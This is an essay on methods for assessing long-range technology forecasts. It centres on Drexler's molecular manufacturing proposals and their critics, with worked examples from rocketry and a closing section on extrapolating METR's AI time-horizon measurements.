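# Judging Long-Range Technology Forecasts: Arguing on Their Own Terms or Waiting for the Field to Mature

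## What the dispute is about

A long-range technology forecast describes a machine or process that nobody can build yet, and often what would happen if somebody did. People disagree about how to assess such forecasts. Some grant the forecaster's assumptions and check whether the conclusions follow. Others start with what laboratories can do now and postpone judgement on the rest until there is something to measure. Both approaches have a long history in nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and artificial intelligence (AI).

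The American engineer K. Eric Drexler has argued since the 1980s that molecular machines could build large objects with atomic precision, eventually in factories small enough to stand on a desk. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced an exchange of letters about this claim between Drexler and Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. Smalley argued that if the design's tools resembled enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in living cells, they would have to work in water and so could never make steel or a crystal of silicon. If they worked without water, he said, Drexler had to explain to chemists a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories contain no enzymes, and that machinery moving the reacting molecules into position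 would provide the control Smalley was asking for.

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering raised a different kind of objection in 2004. They reported that they had "seen no evidence" in peer-reviewed journals that such tiny machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or in industry. Nick Beckstead quotes the passage in *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a brief survey for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and adds that only two pages of the academies' report discuss the subject. Those pages may also concern an older notion, a machine able to make almost anything, which Drexler distinguishes from his factories. Beckstead discloses that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford. Smalley's objection could be answered with a calculation or a proposed reaction, whereas the academies' remark describes the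 state of a field and would lose its force once the papers and companies appeared.

Testing a forecast on its own terms means granting its stated assumptions and asking whether its conclusions follow from them. The assessor need not believe the assumptions but must get them right, which can be difficult. Smalley and Drexler could not agree even on whether the design called for enzyme-like tools. Unstated assumptions matter as well. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) cite J. R. Lucas, who argued that AI is impossible because any sufficiently powerful consistent formal system contains a true sentence it cannot prove. They point out that Lucas implicitly treats a program running on a real computer as an ideal reasoner that instantly proves everything provable from its rules. They say this assumption may be right or wrong,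 but it is one of the points on which the two sides actually disagree.

The other camp waits until a field is mature enough to test a forecast's decisive claims by experiment or with working devices. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review requested by the US Congress, took this approach to Drexler's proposals. It accepted that his arguments rest on established science but found them hard to evaluate because many of the underlying concepts had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. It concluded that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies of the systems he proposed "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

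### The two technologies

In *Molecular Engineering* (1981), Drexler proposed that the ability to design proteins would lead to machinery that positions reactive groups of atoms precisely. He later named the long-term goal molecular manufacturing, because "nanotechnology" had come to cover so much else; many writers now call it atomically precise manufacturing. In the developed version, a factory takes in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. Conveyors carry them to tiny positioning devices, which bring reactive molecules together so that a bond forms or breaks at a chosen spot. In this process, called mechanosynthesis, the machinery controls which molecules meet and where, whereas in ordinary solution chemistry they meet by drifting about in a liquid. Larger devices join the small parts into bigger ones until they have made a product of everyday size,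 which can be another factory. Drexler's figures include positioning to about 0.1 nanometres (roughly the width of an atom), more than a million operations per second in each device, and a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so at exactly those rates, with one atom added per operation, the factory would need some 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working side by side. Nobody can build such a factory, so Drexler argues from physical law and calculation, a practice he calls exploratory engineering.

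Forecasts of advanced AI concern machines that would match or outdo people at every kind of intellectual work. Older writing calls this "AI". Armstrong and colleagues do too, though they note that "artificial general intelligence" is less ambiguous. Forecasters have proposed several routes to it, including scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer, and have predicted effects ranging from mass unemployment to extreme danger. AI systems are in daily use in 2026 and researchers can experiment on them, whereas in nanotechnology nobody has a molecular factory to experiment on. People dispute how much the behaviour of existing AI systems reveals about more capable successors.

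### Four claims in one forecast

Long-range technology forecasts usually combine four claims: that a technology is possible, that it will arrive by a certain date, that it will have certain consequences, and that people should act now. A reader can accept any of the first three and reject the next, and evidence for one claim is often no help in judging another.

The evidence on whether molecular manufacturing is possible comes from chemistry and physics. It concerns whether two molecules pushed together by a machine would react as intended or in some other way. Smalley expected some other reaction in most cases, and thought the list of reactions that would work reliably must be "a very, very short list". The proposal to simulate a scanned brain depends on whether a scan can capture whatever in the brain produces thought, and whether a computer could run the result. Answering these questions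 would not establish when either technology would be developed.

Predicting a date requires evidence about money, people and rates of progress. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, told Open Philanthropy that a form of the technology able to change society or endanger it might be a decade away, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. The other three specialists it interviewed expected this to take longer, though they generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle. Someone can consistently say that the technology is possible and decline to give a date. *Paths Pioneers and Progress*, a chapter from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, takes a similar position, treating the timetable as unpredictable because it depends on which research people choose to pursue.

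In AI, Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would pass his test about 30% of the time. In the test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Anyone can now check that forecast, but a miss would not settle whether a machine can ever pass. Timing was also at issue in 2011, when Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the AI expert Mark Greaves called Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a radical break in 2045 "far-fetched", as Nautilus reports, notably because science was unlikely to understand the human brain so soon.

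Claims about consequences are conditional, and they can be true even if the technology never comes. Part of Drexler's case here is mechanics. Moving parts a million times smaller can cycle a million times as often, which raises a factory's output per kilogram of machinery by the same factor. He then says that a country that failed to develop the technology would in effect disarm itself. Mechanics cannot establish this second claim, which depends on what the factories could make, how quickly rivals could copy them and how governments behave under threat. The economist Robin Hanson's AI scenario is also conditional. As Armstrong and colleagues summarise it, a machine with human-level abilities would put ordinary people out of work on a mass scale if it cost little to run and others could copy it easily. One would test this claim by examining wages, costs and the demand for labour rather than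 the engineering.

The dispute is also about what to do. In 2003 Drexler wanted an independent scientific review and a coordinated engineering programme. Open Philanthropy considered paying for policy research but noted that such work might be better left until experts agreed on whether the technology was feasible. Its interviewees thought a close observer of the field was very unlikely to be taken by surprise unless a government ran a secret programme, which is one reason to think that waiting could be safe. This evidence about warning time would matter to the decision even if everyone accepted Drexler's physics.

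The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly wrote that nobody is entitled to assume that human-level AI will not exist in 2050, so it is important to consider that it may arrive within 50 years. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected that Bostrom had slid from "we cannot be sure" to "equally likely". The charge is a little harsh, since Bostrom asks people in that passage to consider a possibility and does not assign it a probability. But Nordmann is right that uncertainty alone does not show how much attention a possibility deserves.

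A made-up example shows how the claims depend on one another. Suppose an assessor gives a technology a 50% chance of being feasible, a 20% chance of arriving within 30 years if it is feasible, and a 50% chance of causing serious harm if it arrives. The chance of serious harm within 30 years is then the product of the three, or 5%. Someone who mentions only the last step will make the risk sound ten times as high. What to do also depends on how bad the harm would be, how much preparation would cost and whether preparing early would help.

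### When a field counts as mature

"Wait until the field is mature" sounds like a clear instruction, but people who give it can have quite different things in mind.

On the strictest reading, a field is mature only once it has produced a working device. By that standard molecular manufacturing is immature, and Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, still describe the wider field as in its early stages. This standard is met too late to help anyone who wants advance notice, because a working device already shows that the technology is possible.

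On a looser reading, the question is whether anyone has tested a key step. The National Research Council already had relevant experiments to report in 2006. In 2000 a group led by Saw-Wai Hla used a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose needle can image and move single atoms, to take molecules through every elementary step of a simple organic reaction. In 2004 scientists in Australia introduced single phosphorus atoms into a silicon crystal at chosen sites. They covered the silicon with one layer of hydrogen atoms, removed selected atoms with current from the needle's tip, and used the remaining pattern as a mask for further chemistry. These experiments showed that chemistry at a chosen site was possible, but whether that was the key step is arguable. They were slow and very difficult, and the Australian method used an electric current, whereas Drexler's factories would press molecules together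 a million times a second.

The third thing people may mean is an established research community, and the answer depends on where one draws the field's borders. The US budget for 2015 gave the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the government's umbrella programme, more than $1.5 billion. According to Open Philanthropy, the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 in 2013 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. Around the fiftieth anniversary of the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture on small-scale engineering, Adam Keiper complained in The New Atlantis that none of the federal money had gone to the kind of nanotechnology Drexler proposed. The physicist Richard Jones replied beneath the article that the story was more complicated. By then Drexler was looking to machines and structures made of DNA, work that grew out of mainstream research on self-assembly, in which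 molecules arrange themselves. The community is large if it includes those laboratories, but *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, in The New Atlantis, describes the people designing molecular factories as "a tiny group of researchers".

In 2006, molecular manufacturing had some tested steps, no device, and a community that could be counted as either very large or almost nonexistent. Advanced AI, by contrast, has a very large community and many working systems, but assessors can still dispute which experiment on those systems would count as a test of the decisive claim that machines will outdo people at everything.

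### Physical possibility and technical feasibility

Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "possible". Something is physically possible if no known law of nature rules it out, and technically feasible if people could build it by a sequence of achievable steps. Nordmann complains that promises about nanotechnology often conflate the two, as though engineers could make anything physically possible.

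The National Research Council committee made the same distinction for molecular structures. A chemist can use a model to show that a structure would be stable, and so could exist, but the model doesn't show how to make it, and making it may require tools that nobody can build. Analysis can therefore be far ahead of construction, and Drexler's side agrees. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* claims that scientists could have analysed molecular nanotechnology, though not built it, with knowledge already forty years old.

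Assembly errors show how wide the gap between physical possibility and feasibility can be. The committee observed that in simple self-assembly, mistakes become more likely as the number of parts grows, because nothing corrects them. If a process goes wrong once in a million joins, an object with a million joins comes out perfect about 37% of the time, and one with ten million comes out perfect about once in 22,000 attempts. A factory using that process would be useless for the larger object even though each join is possible. Living cells and ordinary factories get round this problem by sorting parts, correcting faults and limiting how the parts can move. Drexler's designs rely on spare components that take over when others fail. Proving that each join obeys the laws of physics does not show whether such measures would work at the scale he has in mind.

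The gap also appears in AI. Nordmann cites the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who distinguishes machines that exist in the purely mathematical sense from devices that someone could physically build. A program that can carry on any conversation may exist mathematically but need more memory or time than any real computer could provide.

Drexler's critics fall on different sides of this distinction. Smalley thought Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. Jones told Open Philanthropy that he could not see how anyone would get from soft, protein-like machines to the hard, dry ones of the mature design, though he could not rule it out on technical grounds. Drexler had sketched a route in which chemists would first make molecular machines that work in liquid, use those to gain some control over where reactions happen, and then build better machines with that control. In 2006 the committee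 judged that the arguments for such systems "do not yet constitute a research strategy or a research plan".

Nordmann argues that the confusion burdens the public. This is part of his wider case against speculative ethics, the ethical analysis of technologies that may never exist. Jones quotes him in *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about a meeting they both attended. Nordmann writes that, as a citizen, he is "overtaxed" if he must believe in, and even prepare for, a world where humans soon engineer "everything that does not contradict outright a few laws of nature". He wanted scientists and engineers to say publicly which things are merely physically possible and which are technically feasible. He also wanted a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility, which is close to what Drexler had asked Smalley to support in 2003.

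## Arguing from physical law: exploratory engineering

Exploratory engineering, which Drexler also calls theoretical applied science, resembles the early stage of ordinary design work, when an engineer sketches a machine and calculates whether it would run. LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* explains that the purpose is to understand what a future manufacturing process could make rather than to develop a product.

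### How the method works

The engineer first picks a capability, such as positioning reactive molecules to within a tenth of a nanometre, and asks whether any machine could have it. One workable design is enough to show that one could, but ruling it out means showing that every possible design fails, which usually takes a law of nature.

Next the engineer decides what science to rely on. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler (2013) excludes unknown or poorly understood phenomena and works from textbook principles. He argues that surprising machines can still result, because most innovation in engineering involves no new science. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes a stricter version of the rule from an appendix to Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). This version rejects any device that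 would break the second law of thermodynamics or need a material stronger than those already known or described by accepted models. It places the burden of proof for each part on the designer rather than the critic.

The engineer then adds wide safety margins. At the molecular scale, heat makes every part shake, occasionally hard enough to slip into a wrong position. Drexler wants the energy barrier against such a slip to be, typically, more than 50 times *kT*, the usual measure of thermal energy at a given temperature. The chance that any one vibration carries a part over a barrier of height *E* is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). If a part vibrates 10¹³ times a second, a plausible rate for atoms, a barrier of 50 *kT* lets it slip about once in 16 years. With half that barrier, it slips more than a hundred times a second. Even with the higher barrier, a factory with 5 × 10¹⁵ devices, each with one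 such part, would have about ten million slips every second, so the design also needs spare parts.

Drexler also prefers designs that are easy to analyse over designs that are efficient or easy to make. He chooses stiff structures, such as diamond, in which strong bonds tie each atom to several neighbours. A protein chain could fold in a huge number of ways that differ only slightly in energy, so a small error in a model may lead it to predict the wrong shape. A stiff lattice has hardly any alternative shapes, so the same error does little harm. Drexler concedes that these structures will be among the hardest to synthesise. With present tools, he says, researchers must choose between devices that laboratories can aim to build and devices that computers can model reliably.

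Drexler had made a similar argument about proteins in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book for general readers. He noted that biochemists could not predict how a long natural protein would fold, and that some had despaired of designing proteins soon. He replied that designers do not have to use natural proteins and can choose chains whose folding is easy to predict.

Exploratory engineering arguments aim to establish a lower bound. If a deliberately conservative design has a certain calculated speed, the best machine anyone could build would be at least that fast. This holds only if the analysis has left out nothing that would stop the machine working. A tenfold margin against friction doesn't help if two molecules react in the wrong way, and Drexler's critics in chemistry concentrated on the reactions. Not everyone who checks the calculations finds them conservative, either. Rintamaki (2024),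 in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, worked through the book's early chapters and judged that the mathematics holds up well enough to be interesting, even if the machines would be slower or weaker than Drexler suggests. If they would be slower, Drexler's speed figures are not lower bounds.

The method sets aside the question of how to make the machine, because a study limited to parts that laboratories can make today could never show what better tools would make possible. Two of the sixteen chapters in Drexler's *Nanosystems* do cover implementation, and the second of these works backwards from the mature factory to the softer machines that would come first. But the book's performance figures describe a finished factory, and they would be the same if nobody ever found a way to build the first one. The result is therefore a claim about physical possibility, and technical feasibility remains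 open.

The method gives no date for the same reason, as Drexler has said himself. The Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for C02 emissions*, a report on his 2014 talk, quotes his statement that the time required "is unknown". But a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *how and why to read drexler on ai* reports that in 1995 he predicted complete molecular assemblers by 2026, along with the revival of people frozen after death. He could not have derived that date from the physics.

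Cost and demand are also mostly impossible to predict this way. An engineer can estimate the energy and raw materials that a finished factory would use, but not the cost of the research leading to it or whether anyone would buy its products. The abstract of Drexler's 2013 Oxford lecture, *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology*, promises answers to only a "limited yet illuminating range of questions".

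### The rocket equation

Drexler's favourite precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who worked out the principles of space travel before anyone had flown a liquid-fuelled rocket. The historian Patrick McCray (2013) writes in *The Once & Future Nano King* that Tsiolkovsky and other early space and computer pioneers worked in much the same way as Drexler.

A rocket moves by throwing material backwards. If a rocket of mass *m* throws out a small mass *dm* at exhaust speed *u*, it gains speed by *u* × *dm*/*m*. The same kilogram of exhaust therefore adds more speed late in the burn, when the rocket is lighter. Adding up these small gains over the whole burn gives the equation that Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

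velocity change = exhaust speed × ln(initial mass / final mass)

Reaching a low orbit takes a velocity change of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including an allowance for air resistance and gravity during the climb. Kerosene burned with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 3.0 kilometres per second, so the ratio of initial to final mass must be e^(9.4/3.0), or about 23. This leaves only 4.4% of the rocket's lift-off mass for everything other than propellant, including the engines, tanks and cargo. If the engines and tanks weigh a tenth as much as the propellant, they make up 9.6% of the lift-off mass, and the rocket cannot reach orbit even without cargo.

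Splitting the rocket into two stages solves the problem. Each stage supplies half the velocity change and needs a mass ratio of only about 4.8, and the rocket drops the first stage's empty tanks before the second stage fires. On the same assumption about tanks and engines, a rocket weighing 100 tonnes at lift-off burns 79 tonnes of propellant in its first stage and drops 8 tonnes of hardware. The remaining 13 tonnes are the second stage and its cargo, and about 1.7 tonnes of cargo reach orbit.

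In 1903 this kind of reasoning could show that the laws of motion allow a chemical rocket to reach orbit, and it gave engineers numbers to aim for. Those numbers depend heavily on exhaust speed. A single stage would need a mass ratio of 43 at 2.5 kilometres per second, but 8 at 4.5, which is roughly what liquid hydrogen and oxygen give. Tsiolkovsky proposed hydrogen and oxygen, but nobody had built an engine that burned them, so their exhaust speed could only be calculated.

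The equation also did not show whether anyone could pump the propellants fast enough, keep the engine from melting, steer the rocket or separate its stages in flight. Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in 1957. Sputnik's rocket was a modified ballistic missile that the Soviet government had funded to deliver nuclear weapons. Someone who had mastered the equation in 1903 could not have used it to predict that reaching orbit would take 54 years, or who would pay for it.

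Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* quotes Drexler's account of the rocket case. In the early twentieth century, he writes, people lacked the metalworking and expertise to build large space vehicles, but they understood the physics of propulsion and could estimate the weight and strength of large aluminium structures reasonably well. Engineers who studied the matter were therefore confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit. The obstacle for rockets was fabrication, but whether the same is true of molecular factories depends on how well anyone understands the chemistry.

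### Designs that nobody built

In 1958 a group of American physicists that included Theodore Taylor and Freeman Dyson began work on Project Orion, a spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions. It would drop small bombs behind it one after another, and each blast would push on a heavy plate at the rear, with shock absorbers to soften the push before it reached the crew. Debris from a nuclear explosion travels far faster than the exhaust of a chemical rocket. With an effective exhaust speed of 30 kilometres per second, within the range the designers considered, the rocket equation gives a mass ratio to orbit of about 1.4 instead of 23.

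The team flew a small model powered by ordinary explosives in 1959. It still had engineering problems to solve, such as wear on the plate, but it had found no law of nature that ruled the design out. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. The project lost its funding in 1965, and nobody has built an Orion.

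Rintamaki mentions Tsiolkovsky and the computing pioneers Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace to show that a long delay does not prove a technology impossible. The examples support that point, but they do not indicate how often a promising analysis leads to a working machine, because the list leaves out the designs that went nowhere. Tsiolkovsky, for instance, is famous because rockets were eventually built and flew. If engineers produced a thousand sound designs and society built twenty of them, a history of those twenty would suggest that sound designs always succeed. Babbage is also an awkward precedent, since he never completed his general-purpose computer and the machines that eventually succeeded were electronic.

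Orion is evidence against citing Tsiolkovsky to suggest that possible machines tend to get built. It does not refute exploratory engineering, which is meant only to show that a machine is possible. The sample is also biased, because a fatal mistake in an analysis may never come to light if nobody builds the machine. This bias matters more for Drexler. Measuring how reliable such analyses are would require a list of designs that engineers judged sound beforehand and later tried to build, including the failures.

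### From parts to a whole machine

Drexler argues that unproblematic components can be combined into a machine with surprising abilities. But the whole machine may be unlikely to work even if each component is likely to, and Drexler has analysed some levels of his design in much more detail than others. Szabo (1994), in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, observes that *Nanosystems* gives detailed designs for low-level parts such as gears and rods, then proposes two high-level designs for a self-reproducing robot.

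Suppose a machine needs all ten of its parts to work, and each has an independent 90% chance of working. The probability that the machine works is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An assessor who found each part convincing could easily overlook that the machine will probably fail.

Alternatives raise the chance of success. If engineers have five separate designs, each with a 35% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. Alternatives for individual parts help even more. If each of the ten parts has two independent versions, either of which would do, each part's chance rises from 90% to 99%, and the whole machine's rises from 35% to about 90%.

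The computer scientist Marvin Minsky relied on this kind of redundancy in his foreword to *Engines of Creation*. He compared looking far ahead to building a tall, slender tower of reasoning, which nobody should trust. He wrote that each important step should be supported in several ways before starting on the next, and he credited Drexler with doing so. Minsky also supervised Drexler's thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991).

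Both calculations change if the chances are not independent. Suppose all five designs rely on the same chemical reaction, which has a 50% chance of working, and each design has a 70% chance if the reaction works. Each design still has a 35% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.3⁵), or just under 50%, and even a thousand more designs of the same kind could not raise it above 50%. Dependence between the necessary parts of a single machine instead raises its chance of working. If the ten parts all rest on one method of calculation, and so work or fail together, the machine's chance is 90% instead of 35%.

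The strength of Drexler's argument therefore depends largely on whether his alternatives could fail independently. The chapter on mechanosynthesis in *Nanosystems* covers several ways of building diamond, such as adding atoms in small steps, laying down strands and joining clusters. If one fails because a particular tool tip is unstable, another might succeed, but all of them would probably fail if molecules pressed together by a machine do not behave as the models predict. Drexler's proposed route through softer machines offers another way to start, but it does not remove this shared risk as long as it ends at the same stiff, diamond-like factory.

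### Szabo's two positions

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, first defended the method and later decided it was not enough. In *Theoretical Applied Science*, Szabo (1994) answered people who asked why Drexler's followers only talked about nanotechnology and did not build any. He replied that theoretical applied science works out what technology can and cannot do and leaves others to build it, as theoretical computer science does for computers. The method starts from mature, well-tested laws, so Szabo excluded wormholes, which rest on physics that is too new, and dramatic improvements in long-range weather forecasting, which would need scientific progress as well as better engineering.

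He insisted that the method shows what can happen and does not predict what will. He still thought the results mattered for policy, and called any projection of more than fifty years that ignored them "at best complete nonsense". To deal with cost, he suggested "exploratory business plans", with estimates and cash-flow tables for ventures nobody could yet start. He had drawn some up himself, including one for mining gold on Mars. Such plans might show whether there were saleable products along the way to advanced nanotechnology, or only a "product desert" that no company would cross.

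At that time Szabo wrote that Drexler's designs needed no new scientific discovery and that none would invalidate them. But thirteen years later, in *Falsifiable design*, Szabo (2007) argued that mathematical consistency with known physical law is "woefully insufficient" to show that a future technology would work, except in computer science and the simplest physics. The Apollo programme was predictable well in advance because orbits are simple enough to calculate and engineers could enlarge existing rockets with fairly little uncertainty, but he considered it unusual. He now counted new chemical reactions, and new ways of carrying them out, among the things that quickly make prediction unreliable, and mechanosynthesis is a new way of carrying out reactions.

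Szabo took his remedy from patent law. To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for another engineer to build it without further research, and the law requires more detail in unpredictable fields such as chemistry than in mechanics or software. Nobody could meet that standard for a molecular assembler, so Szabo proposed relaxing it to require only enough detail to start a research programme. The designer would list every assumption that no laboratory has tested, and specify experiments that would lead towards a working machine if they succeeded and show that the design probably cannot work if they failed. Szabo wanted a test for deciding which proposals should influence research funding and policy, and he explained to a reader who took him literally that he was not proposing a new legal right.

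Szabo thought scientists were wrong to demand instructions for building the device with today's tools, but he also had no patience with designers who offered no experiments. He said that nobody should base an important decision on an untestable design, even if the only obstacle is that the tools for the test do not exist yet. That rule would exclude some true claims from important decisions. In 1903 nobody could have tested a complete orbital rocket, though engineers could have started on engines and tanks, which is the sort of programme he had in mind. A reader gave a clearer example from Robert Zubrin's plan for a trip to Mars. Its riskiest-looking step was making fuel on Mars for the journey home, and Zubrin had pointed out that this was very easy to test.

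In the discussion that followed, Szabo said that by this standard Drexler's proposal might be less uncertain than some renewable energy technologies, because it had mostly one big unknown, mechanosynthesis, and the rest was mechanical and software engineering that people understand much better. If he was right, mechanosynthesis is like the shared reaction in the example of the five designs. A few well-chosen chemistry experiments could greatly change the odds that the proposal would work, but more drawings of gears would hardly affect them.

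### Hanson on speed and society

The economist Robin Hanson is much less worried about the chemistry. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a response to Drexler's 2013 book *Radical Abundance*, he calls Drexler one of his heroes, says that little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong, and accepts that physical law allows manufacturing far beyond anything people have now. He thinks factories of this kind would probably shorten supply chains and bring the cost of most goods close to the cost of their energy, cooling and raw materials. But he objects that Drexler then writes as though the technology will appear suddenly, which the physics gives no reason to expect.

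He points out that the same physical limits are compatible with steady technological growth for another few centuries, or with growth at a tenth of the present rate for thousands of years. He guessed that the world had come 10% to 30% of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration, and took this to mean one to three more centuries. (At a constant pace, those percentages give about 60 to 240 years.) He asked for better estimates. The pace matters because Drexler's fears of a sudden military imbalance depend on rapid progress. If the capability spreads over two centuries, rivals have a long time to catch up.

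Drexler replied that he had described a potential for rapid change and had not predicted when it would come. He also thought Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. Most research sold as "nanotechnology" was materials science, he said, and projecting from it was a bit like judging the prospects of passenger aircraft by progress in catapults. The relevant progress was in the molecular sciences, where the largest structures that researchers could build with atomic precision had grown from hundreds of atoms to many millions. He said the obstacles to using these abilities faster were mostly conceptual and institutional.

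Hanson conceded that Drexler had not pressed the claim that the technology would come soon, but he did not concede the point about suddenness. Drexler had written that new designs could spread like digital files. Hanson answered that people already share novels, music and software that way, and those products do not improve much faster than they did before. Drexler then pointed to passages in his book on how quickly firms would replace their products once the factories existed, since the delays of prototyping and plant construction would largely disappear. Hanson agreed that a mature technology would transform industry if it arrived all at once. But he questioned how quickly the abilities would arrive, since they might come one reaction at a time, with production lines slowly getting cheaper and more reliable. Hanson's argument is stronger here, because Drexler's mechanism explains why change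 could be fast after the factories work but explains little about the years before.

They also disagreed about what people would want. Hanson read Drexler as saying that most people would feel they had enough, and objected that economists had largely abandoned the idea that human wants run out. Drexler answered that he had been writing about the vital interests of nations, which would have less cause to fight over resources that were no longer scarce. Hanson accepted the correction but found it hard to imagine governments losing interest in resources while their citizens still wanted more. *Nanosystems* could not settle this, because it is a question about politics and human wants.

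One of Hanson's readers raised a different objection to his timetable. The reader wrote that one or two centuries might be right if human minds do all the work, but that sophisticated machine intelligence could speed up the work. On that view, a forecast of when molecular manufacturing will arrive depends partly on a forecast about AI.

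## Extrapolating from present capabilities, and how long-range forecasts have scored

An engineer can show that a machine is physically possible without knowing when anyone will build it. Forecasters estimate the date by starting from what people can already do. They extend a measured trend, compare the technology with similar ones from the past, or ask specialists. Sceptics who say "nobody is close to building this" are also making a forecast, and they rely on the same kinds of evidence.

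### Newcomb's flying machine

In October 1903 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in his essay *The Outlook for the Flying Machine* that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could make a practical aircraft for carrying people long distances. The Wright brothers made their first powered flights that December. One of Newcomb's arguments was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight, so a design that can lift an insect may be unable to lift a person.

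The geometry is correct, but lift also rises with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can still fly if it travels about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb knew that speed would help, but objected that such a machine would fall as soon as it slowed to land. Builders also don't have to enlarge a machine in exact proportion, so his argument did not cover every design.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used Newcomb in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) as an example of a "failure of nerve", in which the forecaster has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. Clarke contrasted this with a "failure of imagination", in which the decisive facts are still unknown and the forecaster does not allow for them. His examples of the second included the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what stars are made of, and the physicist Ernest Rutherford,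 who dismissed atomic energy. About 25 years after Comte's claim, chemists began to work out the composition of stars from their light.

Both failures make a forecaster too pessimistic. Clarke himself was often too optimistic. In the same book's timetable, he predicted that people would land on other planets by about 1980 and colonise them by about 2000.

Testing a forecast on its own terms protects well against a failure of nerve, because an assessor who grants the assumptions and does the calculations has to confront the result. It protects little against a failure of imagination, because the assessor can only work with known facts.

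### Extending a measured trend

Trend extrapolation needs a consistently measured quantity, causes that will keep operating, and a known level at which the predicted event happens. The speed of airliners shows how it can fail. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometres per hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 930. If speeds had kept growing at the same annual percentage rate, airliners in 2026 would fly at more than 20,000 kilometres per hour. They still cruise at about 900, mainly because going much faster costs more than most passengers will pay.

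The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Its researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR hires specialists to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each system, METR fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

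chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

*t* is the time a person needs, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as *t* increases. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because the chance is one half when *t* equals *h*. Horizons at higher success rates can be much shorter. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours. All these horizons measure how long tasks take a person. The AI system itself usually spends much less time working.

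The 2025 paper reported that the 50% horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. It estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, at 320 minutes.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when an AI system will reach a work month of 167 hours (10,020 minutes). Starting from 320 minutes, that is about a 31-fold increase, or just under five doublings (log₂ 31.3 ≈ 4.97). The predicted date depends on which part of the past trend the forecaster extends.

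| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Days from November 2025 | Date for a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 980 | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 650 | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 440 | February 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the projected date by almost a year and a half. Uncertainty about the latest measurement matters less. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. At the fastest rate, that range shifts the date by about three months either way. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Cutting the starting value by the full 20% delays the date by only a third of a doubling time, or one month at the fastest rate and two at the slowest.

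A bigger problem is that 167 hours is far longer than any task METR had tested. The January suite had no task longer than 30 hours. Of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long the others would take. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. A work month is about ten times as long, so the suite could not have shown whether the forecast came true.

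Horizon estimates also became fragile near the top of the task suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes on the ones METR had kept private. When METR's analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it crossed the 50% line at a longer task length.

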